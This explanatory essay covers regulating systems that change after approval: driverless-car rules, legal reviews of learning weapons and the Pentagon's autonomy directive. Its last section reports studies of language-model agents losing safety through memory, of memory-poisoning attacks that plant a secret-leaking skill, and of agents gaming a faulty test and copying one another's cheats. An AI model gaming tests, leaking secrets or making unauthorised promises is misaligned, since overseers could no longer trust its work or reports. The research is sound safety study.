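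On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two parallel texts on automated driving, including a global technical regulation, GTR 26. Countries that have joined the agreement behind GTR 26, including the United States, are expected to start bringing it into their own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

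The other text, UN Regulation 185, lets countries recognise one another's approvals of vehicles. It was still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. That suggests a date in late January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported at the time of the vote that it would take about a month.

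Both texts require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must submit to safety management audits, show that their test methods are credible, record safety-relevant data and report how the cars perform in service. They must also present a safety case, another name for an assurance case. The drafts rely more on this evidence than on tests with fixed pass marks, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

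Because these rules rely on continuing evidence rather than a single test, they come closer to dynamic certification. But approval of a vehicle doesn't always settle where it may operate. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles preserves member states' right to regulate the safe operation of these vehicles in traffic. A German authority could therefore restrict a car to certain roads even if the EU had approved its driving system.

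The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The international motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of a framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### Does the public become the test population?

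Confirmatory testing exposes people to risks they never agreed to take, unlike a drug trial, where participants are told the risks and consent to them. A road worker, for example, may be put at risk by an automated taxi without getting a ride in return. A lower average crash rate wouldn't fully answer this complaint, because some groups could still face more danger than before. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators examine how automated vehicles change the distribution of risk, as well as compare them with human drivers under similar conditions.

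Teamsters California (2026), a trade union body, has taken the objection to court by suing the DMV over its decision to allow heavy driverless trucks. It argues that the agency ignored the risks to other motorists and denied the public meaningful input by avoiding a legal duty to study and publish the economic effects. The union has an interest in protecting drivers' jobs, but its argument about public input doesn't depend on that interest.

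Bakirtzis and colleagues reply that safety matters at every stage and that developers should do the most hazardous tests in controlled places. They also point out that conventional certification often tests a system only once it is built, and sometimes after it is in use. This is a fair answer to the claim that one-time approval spares the public from experiments. A car approved that way also meets situations that nobody tested, and fewer people may be watching when it does.

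The reply doesn't deal with consent. Bakirtzis and colleagues want the people affected to help set a system's requirements, but they don't say what should happen if a neighbourhood refuses to host the tests, or who should compensate anyone who is hurt. They also concede that regulation may at first fail to prevent catastrophic losses.

### Do regulators have the staff and data?

Under dynamic certification, a regulator has to keep reviewing evidence for every pair of use and context, instead of approving a system once and moving on to the next application. A single product with five uses in ten contexts has 50 such pairs. The International Transport Forum warns that the necessary skills are concentrated in private companies and that public authorities will struggle to acquire them.

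Regulators also need to compare incidents with the amount and type of driving. The California State Assembly notes that driverless-car companies reported 927 crashes to the federal government in 12 months. Regulators can't judge from that number alone whether the cars are safe, because it doesn't include how far they drove or under what conditions. The International Transport Forum recommends mandatory reporting of incidents and of test drives in which the automated system disengages, together with the distances driven in each type of environment. A regulator deciding whether to allow the cars on freeways, for example, would need to know how many construction zones they encountered as well as how many they entered by mistake.

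Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest that formal models can reduce the workload by directing attention to the behaviour that leads to losses. In the drone example, this would mean measuring the connection before studying every possible flight path. But they acknowledged in 2024 that their proposal assumes regulators or independent experts can recognise and enforce good behaviour. They warn that without better methods, dynamic certification could become another checklist. They call "deploy and monitor" a "recipe for repeated failures", but an understaffed regulator would probably resort to it.

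### How far is a grid from a street?

The drone model leaves out wind, pedestrians, power lines and everything else between intersections. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that a system that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in the real one. Failing in the model is therefore a good reason to reject a drone, but passing is little evidence that the drone is safe.

Their stronger reply is that the model provides only part of the evidence. Transitional tests should expose the model's mistakes, which the developer then corrects. They add that regulators can simplify the real environment or limit what the system may do, so the model has less to cover. The rooftop landing sites, for example, remove the robot from the problem.

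This works only if the tests find what the model left out. In the model, the robot moves at random, but a real delivery robot follows regular routes and may keep returning to the same doorstep. Treating the robot as an opponent, as a shield does, would be safer but could keep the drone grounded for much longer. The International Transport Forum points out that scenario-based tests have a related weakness, because data on rare situations are scarce and manufacturers may tune their vehicles to a known list of scenarios. It recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and include randomised ones.

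### Which permissions survive an update?

Neither paper by Bakirtzis and colleagues explains what happens to the existing pairs when the system changes. Both papers treat learning as a welcome source of improvement, but an update intended to improve driving around construction zones might also change how a car behaves near schools. If the regulator cancelled every pair after each update, the company could rarely update its cars, but keeping every pair would leave some permissions without valid evidence.

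As a reasonable compromise, the company could compare the two versions on recorded journeys separately for each context, and run new tests only where they differed noticeably. A regulator might suspend permission for freeways but keep it for suburbs. If the car learned while operating, the company would have to repeat the comparison continually, and the regulator would need to decide how much the car could change before its permission lapsed.

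## Weapons that learn after they are fielded

An army with a learning weapon, much like a regulator with a learning car, must decide how far the system can change before its approval lapses. A 1977 treaty obliges most states to check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon, but its drafters did not say when an altered weapon becomes a new one.

### The legal review of weapons

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If its use would be prohibited in all circumstances, the state may not field it. If its use would be prohibited only in some, the reviewers should attach conditions. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence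 Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2025) that some governments wanted an international body to judge new weapons. The idea won little support, so each state reviews its own.

Many states apparently don't review their weapons as Article 36 requires. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that more than 170 states have joined the protocol that contains the article, but fewer than 20 states are known to conduct reviews. The United States is one of them, although it never joined. It has reviewed weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy, and it denies that Article 36 binds states outside the treaty. Israel takes a similar position. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that every state has a comparable duty, because the Geneva Conventions oblige all states to ensure respect for humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct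 of war. Buchan partly agrees. He thinks this general duty requires states to review a weapon before it enters service, but not while they are studying or developing it, and to review it only against humanitarian law.

Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review or how. In Britain, military lawyers from outside the army, navy and air force chains of command do it, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* of 2016. They review a weapon when the ministry decides to fund its development, again when the ministry commits to buying it, and again when the finished weapon enters service. Two lawyers sign each opinion. Britain also reviews weapons bought from states that have already reviewed them, since those states' legal obligations may differ from its own.

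American military lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a specific rule prohibits it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. In each attack, the law also requires soldiers to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. A soldier with a rifle does all of this, but a weapon that selects its own targets takes over part of it, so a reviewer also has to judge how well the weapon does that part. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held people to a standard of "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, and at least two states have written "reasonable certainty" into their rules of engagement. Nobody has settled whether a machine should meet the same standard as a person or a higher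 one.

Buchan expects reviewers to need a lot of help from engineers, and doubts that this will always be enough. A neural network may separate combatants from civilians very well in tests for reasons that nobody can explain. Its compliance may then be "more luck than judgement." If the engineers cannot show that a weapon is predictable and secure, reviewers can restrict it to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control, and they can reject it if those measures are inadequate. He imagines an armed vehicle that identifies combatants accurately when it drives slowly over firm ground in good weather, but much less accurately at speed, on rough ground, in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in the first set of conditions. If the vehicle kept learning, the checklist would gradually stop matching how it performs.

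### When a modified weapon counts as new

States and scholars agree that an altered weapon can need a fresh review, but they differ on which changes require one. Buchan requires a new review when the change is material. Altering network-defence software so that it can pursue attackers into their own networks would qualify, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. The British policy appears stricter because any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review. Under US Army rules, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, as Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

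Suppose a developer retrains a drone to recognise armoured vehicles under snow. A British lawyer would probably call that a new capability. Under Buchan's test, the developer could reply that the drone still does what it always did. The American answer would depend on whether the drone's anticipated effects had changed. They would change a good deal if the new version also mistook snow-covered buses for armoured vehicles, but nobody would know that a review was due until someone discovered the mistake.

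All these rules were developed for changes that people make. There is no obvious reason to exempt changes that a weapon makes to itself, since the danger to civilians is the same. In practice, an engineer who alters a weapon knows it and can consult a lawyer, but a learning weapon may cross the threshold without anyone deciding that it should.

Buchan argues that states need not keep reviewing an AI weapon throughout its life, because only a material change makes it a new weapon. Australia's official guide, by contrast, extends the review of autonomous weapons to their time in service. Buchan's reading seems sufficient for a frozen model. If the model learns in operation, however, engineers would have to monitor the weapon continually to know whether a material change had occurred, and lawyers would review it once one had, so the two positions would differ little in practice.

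A change can also escape review because the law does not treat the system as a weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, Michael Meier, a senior law-of-war adviser to the US Army, describes three programs from Army demonstrations in 2020 and 2021. One turned sensor data into targeting data, another helped to identify targets, and a third, FIRESTORM, matched targets to available weapons. In 2020 FIRESTORM found six ways to strike a particular target. A year later, with an improved algorithm and more sensors and weapons connected, it found 21. Meier writes that none of these programs requires an American weapons review, because a commander still selects the target. British review policy, by contrast, explicitly covers software that processes target data. Buchan likewise thinks Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which recommend people and buildings to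 attack, are means of warfare and need review even though humans make the final decision. If such a program learned from its users' choices, its recommendations could change substantially before the American rules required a weapons lawyer to look at it.

### Reviewing what a weapon might learn

A review before fielding would have to consider everything a learning weapon might come to do. That depends on terrain, weather and the behaviour of an enemy who is trying to confuse it, so the task is probably impossible for all but tightly restricted systems. A later review can examine what the weapon has actually learned, but by then the weapon may have acted on it and carried out an unlawful attack that Article 36 is meant to prevent.

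Legal scholars have proposed a series of reviews that each look ahead. Every review, including the one before fielding, would cover the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next one. This can be written as a condition on sets. Let R(t, T) be the set of behaviours that the weapon could show at any time in the T days after a review on day t. Let L be the set of behaviours that are lawful where the army intends to use it. The weapon may go on learning until the next review only if

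R(t, T) ⊆ L

which means that every behaviour in R(t, T) is also in L. The present behaviour belongs to R(t, T) too, because the weapon might learn nothing. A one-time review is the case in which T is the weapon's entire service life. Since a weapon can learn more in a month than in a day, R(t, T) grows with T, and a short interval is easier to justify than a long one. If the condition holds at every review and no review is late, then a lawyer has considered each behaviour before the weapon can display it.

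The proposal calls for reasonable certainty but does not set a number. A reviewer could define this as a limit on the chance that the weapon leaves L before the next review, but would still have to choose the limit. Combat can also delay reviews, because a weapon may be out of radio contact or behind enemy lines when its lawyer needs to examine it. One safeguard would be for the weapon to stop learning automatically when the review interval expires and keep operating with its model frozen.

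R(t, T) must include the changes an enemy could teach the weapon. Buchan describes an enemy who alters a school bus so that a targeting system takes it for a military transport. This trick works on a frozen system until somebody corrects the model, but an enemy could in principle use repeated deceptions to change how a learning system treats all buses, much as Twitter's users supplied Tay with its material. Engineers can more easily bound how much each update changes a weapon than predict which way an enemy will push it.

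The other set, L, contains the lawful behaviours and is harder to define. Whether harm to civilians is excessive depends on the value of the target and on what the commander knew, so nobody can list the lawful behaviours in advance. Reviewers would have to use a measurable rule strict enough that the behaviours it permits fall well inside L.

### A minimum distance from civilians

The scholars give the example of a weapon that locates and shoots targets. It may learn to do this more effectively, but it must not learn to engage targets closer to civilians than was assumed in its first review, even if it would then destroy more targets.

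Some invented numbers show how this sets the date of the next review. Suppose the reviewers accept strikes at least 200 metres from the nearest civilian, and the weapon at first holds fire whenever anyone is within 260 metres. It updates itself once a day, and its software prevents any update from moving that distance by more than 5 metres. After T days the distance is at least 260 − 5T metres, so the condition is

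260 − 5T ≥ 200, which gives T ≤ 12

The next review is due within 12 days. If it finds that the weapon has moved to 230 metres, only 30 metres remain, and the following review is due within six days. If the weapon has reached 200 metres, it may not learn any further in that direction. In general,

longest interval = remaining margin / fastest rate of learning

An army that cannot easily send lawyers to the front every few days can therefore slow the learning instead. With a limit of 1 metre a day, the first interval would be 60 days.

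The designers could also put the 200-metre limit in a separate component that does not learn, as in the override designs for aircraft and robots. This rule would then not need scheduled reviews. But, as in those designs, the part that supplies the measurements also has to stay fixed or pass its own tests whenever it changes. A weapon that learns to recognise people from moving limbs may stop noticing someone sitting still in a doorway. It would then measure 400 metres to the next person and fire.

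### Optimising and modifying

The proposal separates two kinds of learning. A weapon optimises when it finds better means to a fixed goal, for example by learning how far ahead of a moving vehicle to aim. It modifies its behaviour when the change goes beyond such gains in efficiency. Only modification would need a new legal review.

If the goal alone decided which was which, the distinction would soon fail. Suppose that at the time of the review, one shot in 1,000 would injure a civilian 200 metres away. The weapon then learns to fire sooner, with less steady aim, because it hits more fleeing vehicles that way, and the rate rises to one in 200. Its goal is still to locate and shoot, and it has kept its distance, but each shot is now five times as likely to injure a civilian.

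The scholars anticipate this problem. In their legal sense, learning counts as optimisation only if it does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour, and anything that changes the kind or degree of danger to civilians calls for a human review. This definition works for the hasty weapon, but it is hard to apply because somebody has to measure the risk to decide whether a review is necessary, and that measurement is a large part of the review. By the rule of three, confirming that the injury rate is still at most one in 1,000 shots would take 3,000 shots without an injury. Few weapons will fire that often between reviews, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation.

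Bio-creep is possible here too, since each update in a series could raise the risk too little to notice and look like optimisation. The developer should therefore compare each updated version of the weapon with the one that the lawyers reviewed.

The distinction is more useful to a designer than to a lawyer in the field. Before the weapon enters service, its developer can let the part that calculates the aim learn and freeze the parts that identify targets and decide whether to fire. Even learning that sounds purely protective needs some care, because a single update to a shared neural network may both improve the weapon's recognition of civilians, which raises little legal objection, and loosen its built-in restraints, which is plainly unacceptable. For instance, an update may improve the recognition of people on foot while making it worse for people in cars.

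### Weapons that learn separately

If each weapon learns from its own experience, an army that fields 500 identical drones may soon have 500 different ones. Suppose each has a 1% chance of learning something outside the reviewed set before its next review, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

To keep the chance for the whole fleet below 5%, the chance for each drone must be about one in 10,000.

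Separate learning also makes it harder to pool evidence, as it does when hospitals use local versions of a device. Suppose each of 500 drones has completed six engagements without a mistake. If they all run the same frozen model, that model has 3,000 clean trials. If each drone has become its own version, its six clean trials show only that its failure rate is probably below 39%. The other drones' records would still be some evidence about it, since they all started out alike, but how much depends on how far they have diverged.

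Researchers have worked on automated tests that would let a weapon report its own changes and signal when it needs a legal review. Lawyers would then not have to inspect every unit. But the report would have to cover what the weapon no longer detects, which the weapon itself is poorly equipped to identify.

Alternatively, the drones could collect data without learning from it. Engineers would combine the data, train one new version, test it, have it reviewed and send it to every drone. This approach, called versioned updating, gives the lawyers a single model to examine. However, it is slower and needs a working link to the drones, and a mistake in the new version would appear in all 500 at once.

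### Updates against enemy deception

Armies say they lack time. McKee and Colclough, both US Army lawyers, describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them as military targets. The army has to update the software, and the enemy will soon try something else. To stay effective, each side would have to adapt in the field, sometimes within hours. McKee and Colclough see the same cycle in Ukraine, where one side's innovation quickly leads to the other's and both sides are moving towards autonomous weapons.

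A single office in Washington's legal chain reviews weapons on behalf of the US Army's top lawyer. McKee and Colclough call this a single point of failure that cannot keep up. They suggest letting legal advisers in combat units do a preliminary review, with final approval further up. They would also let the legal staff of a theatre of war, such as Europe, decide certain categories of case. Headquarters could review the basic system once and leave that staff to check later modifications. A streamlined board could put urgent cases first, using software to help sort them.

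Combining one basic review with quick local checks resembles the change control plan for a medical device, and it could work for the same reason. If the first review specifies which parts may be retrained, on what data and with what tests, a local lawyer only has to decide whether an update stayed within those terms. Without such terms, the lawyer has to do a full review with fewer resources. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge for that, or the expertise in every relevant area of law. McKee and Colclough leave open the central question of when retraining a lawful weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

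Britain has a simpler legal review for weapons that its forces need developed or altered quickly in response to events on the battlefield. Its lawyers can give their advice orally if necessary and send fuller written advice later, so the legal opinion itself need not take long.

Gathering the evidence behind the opinion may take longer. A network retrained to recognise tanks covered with tyres might also mistake a farm lorry carrying tyres for a tank. To show that it does so for fewer than 1% of such lorries, the developer needs to test it on about 300 varied pictures of them and find no mistakes. An army with a good library of images could run that test in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought to test the network on lorries. Developers updating a network under pressure tend to have plenty of pictures of the new deception but few of the harmless things that resemble it.

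Goussac and Liivoja attribute the problem partly to the way armies buy software. An AI system needs regular changes to stay safe and effective, so acquiring one is more like paying for a service than buying a product, but legal reviews fit a process that ends with delivery. The manufacturer also holds much of the performance data, and contracts may prevent the state from seeing it. Goussac and Liivoja would rather states examine which of a system's functions the law regulates than argue over whether it is "new" or a "weapon". That approach would bring a retrained target recogniser under review more reliably than any definition of a material change.

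### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 contains the most detailed public rules for changes to autonomous weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and last published a revision in January 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), written by the leader of the group that drafted the original directive, goes through the revised text. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator activates it. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

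Developers must test a weapon before fielding it, including for unanticipated behaviour, and must keep collecting data afterwards. After any further change to the system, they must test it again to confirm that critical safety features have not deteriorated. These tests must identify new operating states (modes such as searching, tracking or engaging), and each new or revised state needs additional testing. If the rules for moving between states change, the whole system may need retesting. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of how an operating state might change.

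The directive does not forbid learning in operation. Read literally, though, it would require a weapon that updates itself every minute to be tested every minute, which is close to a ban unless the tests can run automatically. Retraining a network can also change the point at which a weapon moves from tracking to engaging without adding a new state, so testers who looked only for new states could miss the most dangerous kind of change. The broader duty to test every change covers this case in principle.

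The developer must also show before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and must have a way to notice changes in its data, use and surroundings. The reprogramming requirement helps with problems like the tyres, and it also means the Pentagon expects approved weapons to change.

Most weapons that can attack on their own also need a senior review. Three high officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. An approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Scharre considers this requirement, added in 2023, particularly consequential. The more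 broadly officials write the first approval, the fewer changes require another senior review. If they approved a weapon that recognises "armoured vehicles, including camouflaged ones", the tyre update would need new tests but no new senior review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and since 2023 any one of the officials involved has been able to request a waiver. Scharre describes the clause as an escape from the approval process. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing, and separate Pentagon rules still require the legal review. The defence act for 2026 now requires that Congress be told about each waiver.

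### A rewrite ordered in 2026

These rules may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, it requires Directive 3000.09 to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so parts of the 2023 text may already be out of date. An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but it also gives each administration a regular opportunity to loosen the rules.

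Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough for adequate analysis. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an accident. An ally could then restrict American access to its bases or airspace.

Congress has been considering whether to put the rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would make the existing review process a legal requirement and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record would be especially useful for weapons that learn, because it could warn operators when another unit has behaved oddly. The House committee's draft left more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote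 in the summer, it was unclear whether the Senate's provisions would survive.

The draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's independent test office, which also decides under the 2023 directive how to retest a changed weapon. The department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile the military is building an organisation to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set early deadlines for it. A command that fields more weapons and updates them faster will produce more versions to test, and the test office would have less money to test them.

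### Is any learning weapon in service?

There appears to be no public record of a fielded weapon that learns in operation. Israel's Iron Dome, which Buchan discusses, decides which incoming rockets to intercept and adjusts its missiles' course in flight. In doing so, it responds to new measurements, which does not require it to change what it has learned. The AI agents that flew the X-62A test aircraft received their updates on the ground between flights.

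This is weak evidence because states usually classify their weapons reviews. American officials have not confirmed whether they have developed any lethal autonomous weapons, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the Pentagon largely unwilling to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review. Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether a weapon had learned overnight or received new software.

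Still, an army has good military reasons to prefer versioned updates. Commanders want to know what a weapon will do, and a model retrained at a base can learn from the whole force's experience. Onboard learning is attractive mainly when jamming cuts the weapon off for long periods or conditions change faster than anyone can send an update.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal group of government experts since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2019 it adopted 11 guiding principles. They repeat the duty to review new weapons and call for risk assessments throughout design, testing and deployment, but none deals specifically with a weapon that changes itself. The group has considered political declarations and binding regulation. Buchan's 2026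 article describes states as still considering whether they need a new treaty.

Some participants have addressed learning directly. In a 2018 paper, China listed five features of the weapons it thought the talks should cover. One was "evolution", meaning the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect. Another was that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A ban on weapons with all five features would still allow almost any weapon an army would want to buy, including a learning weapon with an off switch.

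Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, banning those that target people, and limiting the rest. The first ban would include many weapons that learn in operation, because a commander may not be able to predict their effects well enough to judge whether an attack will spare civilians. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want to ban all lethal autonomous weapons, partly because of the risk of malfunction and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable.

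The United States does not support a ban. It argued in 2018 that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. In 2022, it proposed good practices for legal review together with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain. By November 2024, 58 states supported a non-binding declaration on the military use of AI, which also relies on legal reviews. Supporters of this approach argue that existing law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A reviewer can set conditions to suit a particular weapon, whereas a treaty has to define a whole class of technology in advance. A ban on learning would also do harm if it prevented a weapon from learning to spare more civilians.

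In principle, national review and the ICRC's proposed ban should often reach the same result. If nobody can describe how a weapon might behave before its next review, it fails the review condition, and it is also the kind of unpredictable weapon the ICRC wants to ban. The two approaches differ over who decides. Under Article 36, the state that wants the weapon judges it, usually in secret, and most states seem not to conduct reviews at all. National review therefore works well for governments that are trying to obey the law but only weakly restrains others. Goussac and Liivoja, who strongly favour reviews, concede that reviews do not have the same effect as international rules. They recommend that states at least be open about how they conduct reviews.

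A treaty would also be hard to enforce, because states have not agreed on a way to verify one another's military AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon's ability to learn may depend on a software setting that its owner can switch on after the inspectors leave.

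## Language-model agents that change through use

A language-model agent can change through ordinary use, even when nobody retrains its model, whereas a weapon's owner may have to switch learning on. Each time the agent acts, software gives the model a text containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, notes from the agent's memory, descriptions of its tools and sometimes messages from other agents. The next action depends on both this text and the model's weights, so new notes can change the action even if the weights stay the same. In the bank experiments of Tablan and colleagues, memory let models with frozen weights complete 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

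An approval that identifies an agent by its model's weights would treat it as the same system on its first day and after a year of accumulating notes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts that can each change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which is the order in which the system carries out its steps and combines their results. Checking the weights can detect changes to the model but not to the other three parts.

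### Losing safety through experience

Shao and colleagues call self-improvement with unintended harmful results "misevolution". To test the effect of memory, they had a coding agent work on ordinary software faults for three rounds and write down useful strategies. They then asked it for harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals only to 66.9%.

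A simulated customer-service agent changed more abruptly. The researchers ran it for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its safety changed little through round 50, and the tests up to then gave no warning that it would collapse at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

When an agent reuses a tool it wrote for an earlier task, it can carry the tool's flaws into the new task. In a test with 25 pairs of tasks, the first task gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second task called for the same tool in a situation where a flaw could do damage, such as unpacking an archive crafted to write files outside the destination folder. Averaged over eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases.

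Workflow changes can be just as hard to judge by inspection. After an optimiser rearranged one system's steps to raise its coding score, the system refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. The new workflow simply made three attempts at each task and selected one, but the selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

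Memory can cause trouble even when everything in it is harmless. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that reads about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees. It stores a summary giving that range for European staff, then tells a third employee, "You will receive £20,000," a promise nobody had authorised.

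Counting such violations over time would not show that memory causes them. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran agents on old emails from the energy company Enron, violations also accumulated for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. They therefore saved the agent's memory at several lengths, gave the agent the same requests with each saved memory, and compared its answers with those of a copy that had no memory.

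They also tested agents that work directly on a developer's computer, where they had planted passwords as traps. Each agent had up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work in memory. In all seven combinations of model and software platform, longer memories led agents to expose more passwords, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's failure rate reached 10% on one platform (two of 20 tasks) and 30% on the other (six of 20). With so few tasks, the consistent increase across all seven combinations is better evidence than the exact rates.

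Memory design made a large difference among the office assistants. Those that favoured recent notes stayed fairly stable, while those that searched widely through old notes tended to get worse. In a medical scenario, a monitor that inspected the retrieved notes before the agent answered caught 97% of violations, but its published scores imply that nearly half of its alarms were false.

An attacker can exploit an agent's memory. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to add a script that sends a project's secret settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard. The agent saves the procedure as a skill, a file of instructions for reuse. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent follows the skill and installs the leaking script again.

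Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method on sequences that alternated malicious and harmless tasks. They then deleted everything except the saved skills and gave the agents three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 still caused harm in the new session. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so an operator who looked only at usefulness might have approved of it. Filtering skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. The attacker supplied half of the tasks the agents learned from, which made the test severe, and every agent ran on the same underlying model. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) warns against saving a lesson permanently just because it worked on the task at hand, since it may be an unsafe shortcut or apply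 too broadly.

Agents can also lose knowledge when they rewrite their own instructions. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues had six models rewrite expert-written skills 30 times without testing the results. The average success rate on one benchmark fell by 7.1 percentage points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the last. Across three benchmarks, the models kept 84.2% of the points they would reliably have written themselves, but just 23.1% of those that only the expert had supplied. The experiment measured ability, not safety, but rewriting could presumably also remove safety precautions that only an expert would think of.

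### Cheating that spreads between agents

The text an agent reads may include other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents copy cheating from one another. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each working session separately. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

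The models' weights were the same throughout. Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid suggests that the accepted label may act as permission, or that the teammate's code may supply a method that works. There is evidence for both explanations. When agents had no example to copy, one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which suggests that the example itself matters.

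Catching the cheats was only a partial defence. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the shared record also cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted.

In networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When those agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated. The habit lasted longer within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. Cheating spread easily while the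 examples remained in view, but the experiments do not show whether it would last in a permanent memory.

Gpt-5.6-luna ran about 80% of the sessions, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Other models behaved very differently. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another. An examiner who tests each agent alone could still miss a serious problem, and Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work.

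### Two products trained on users' reactions

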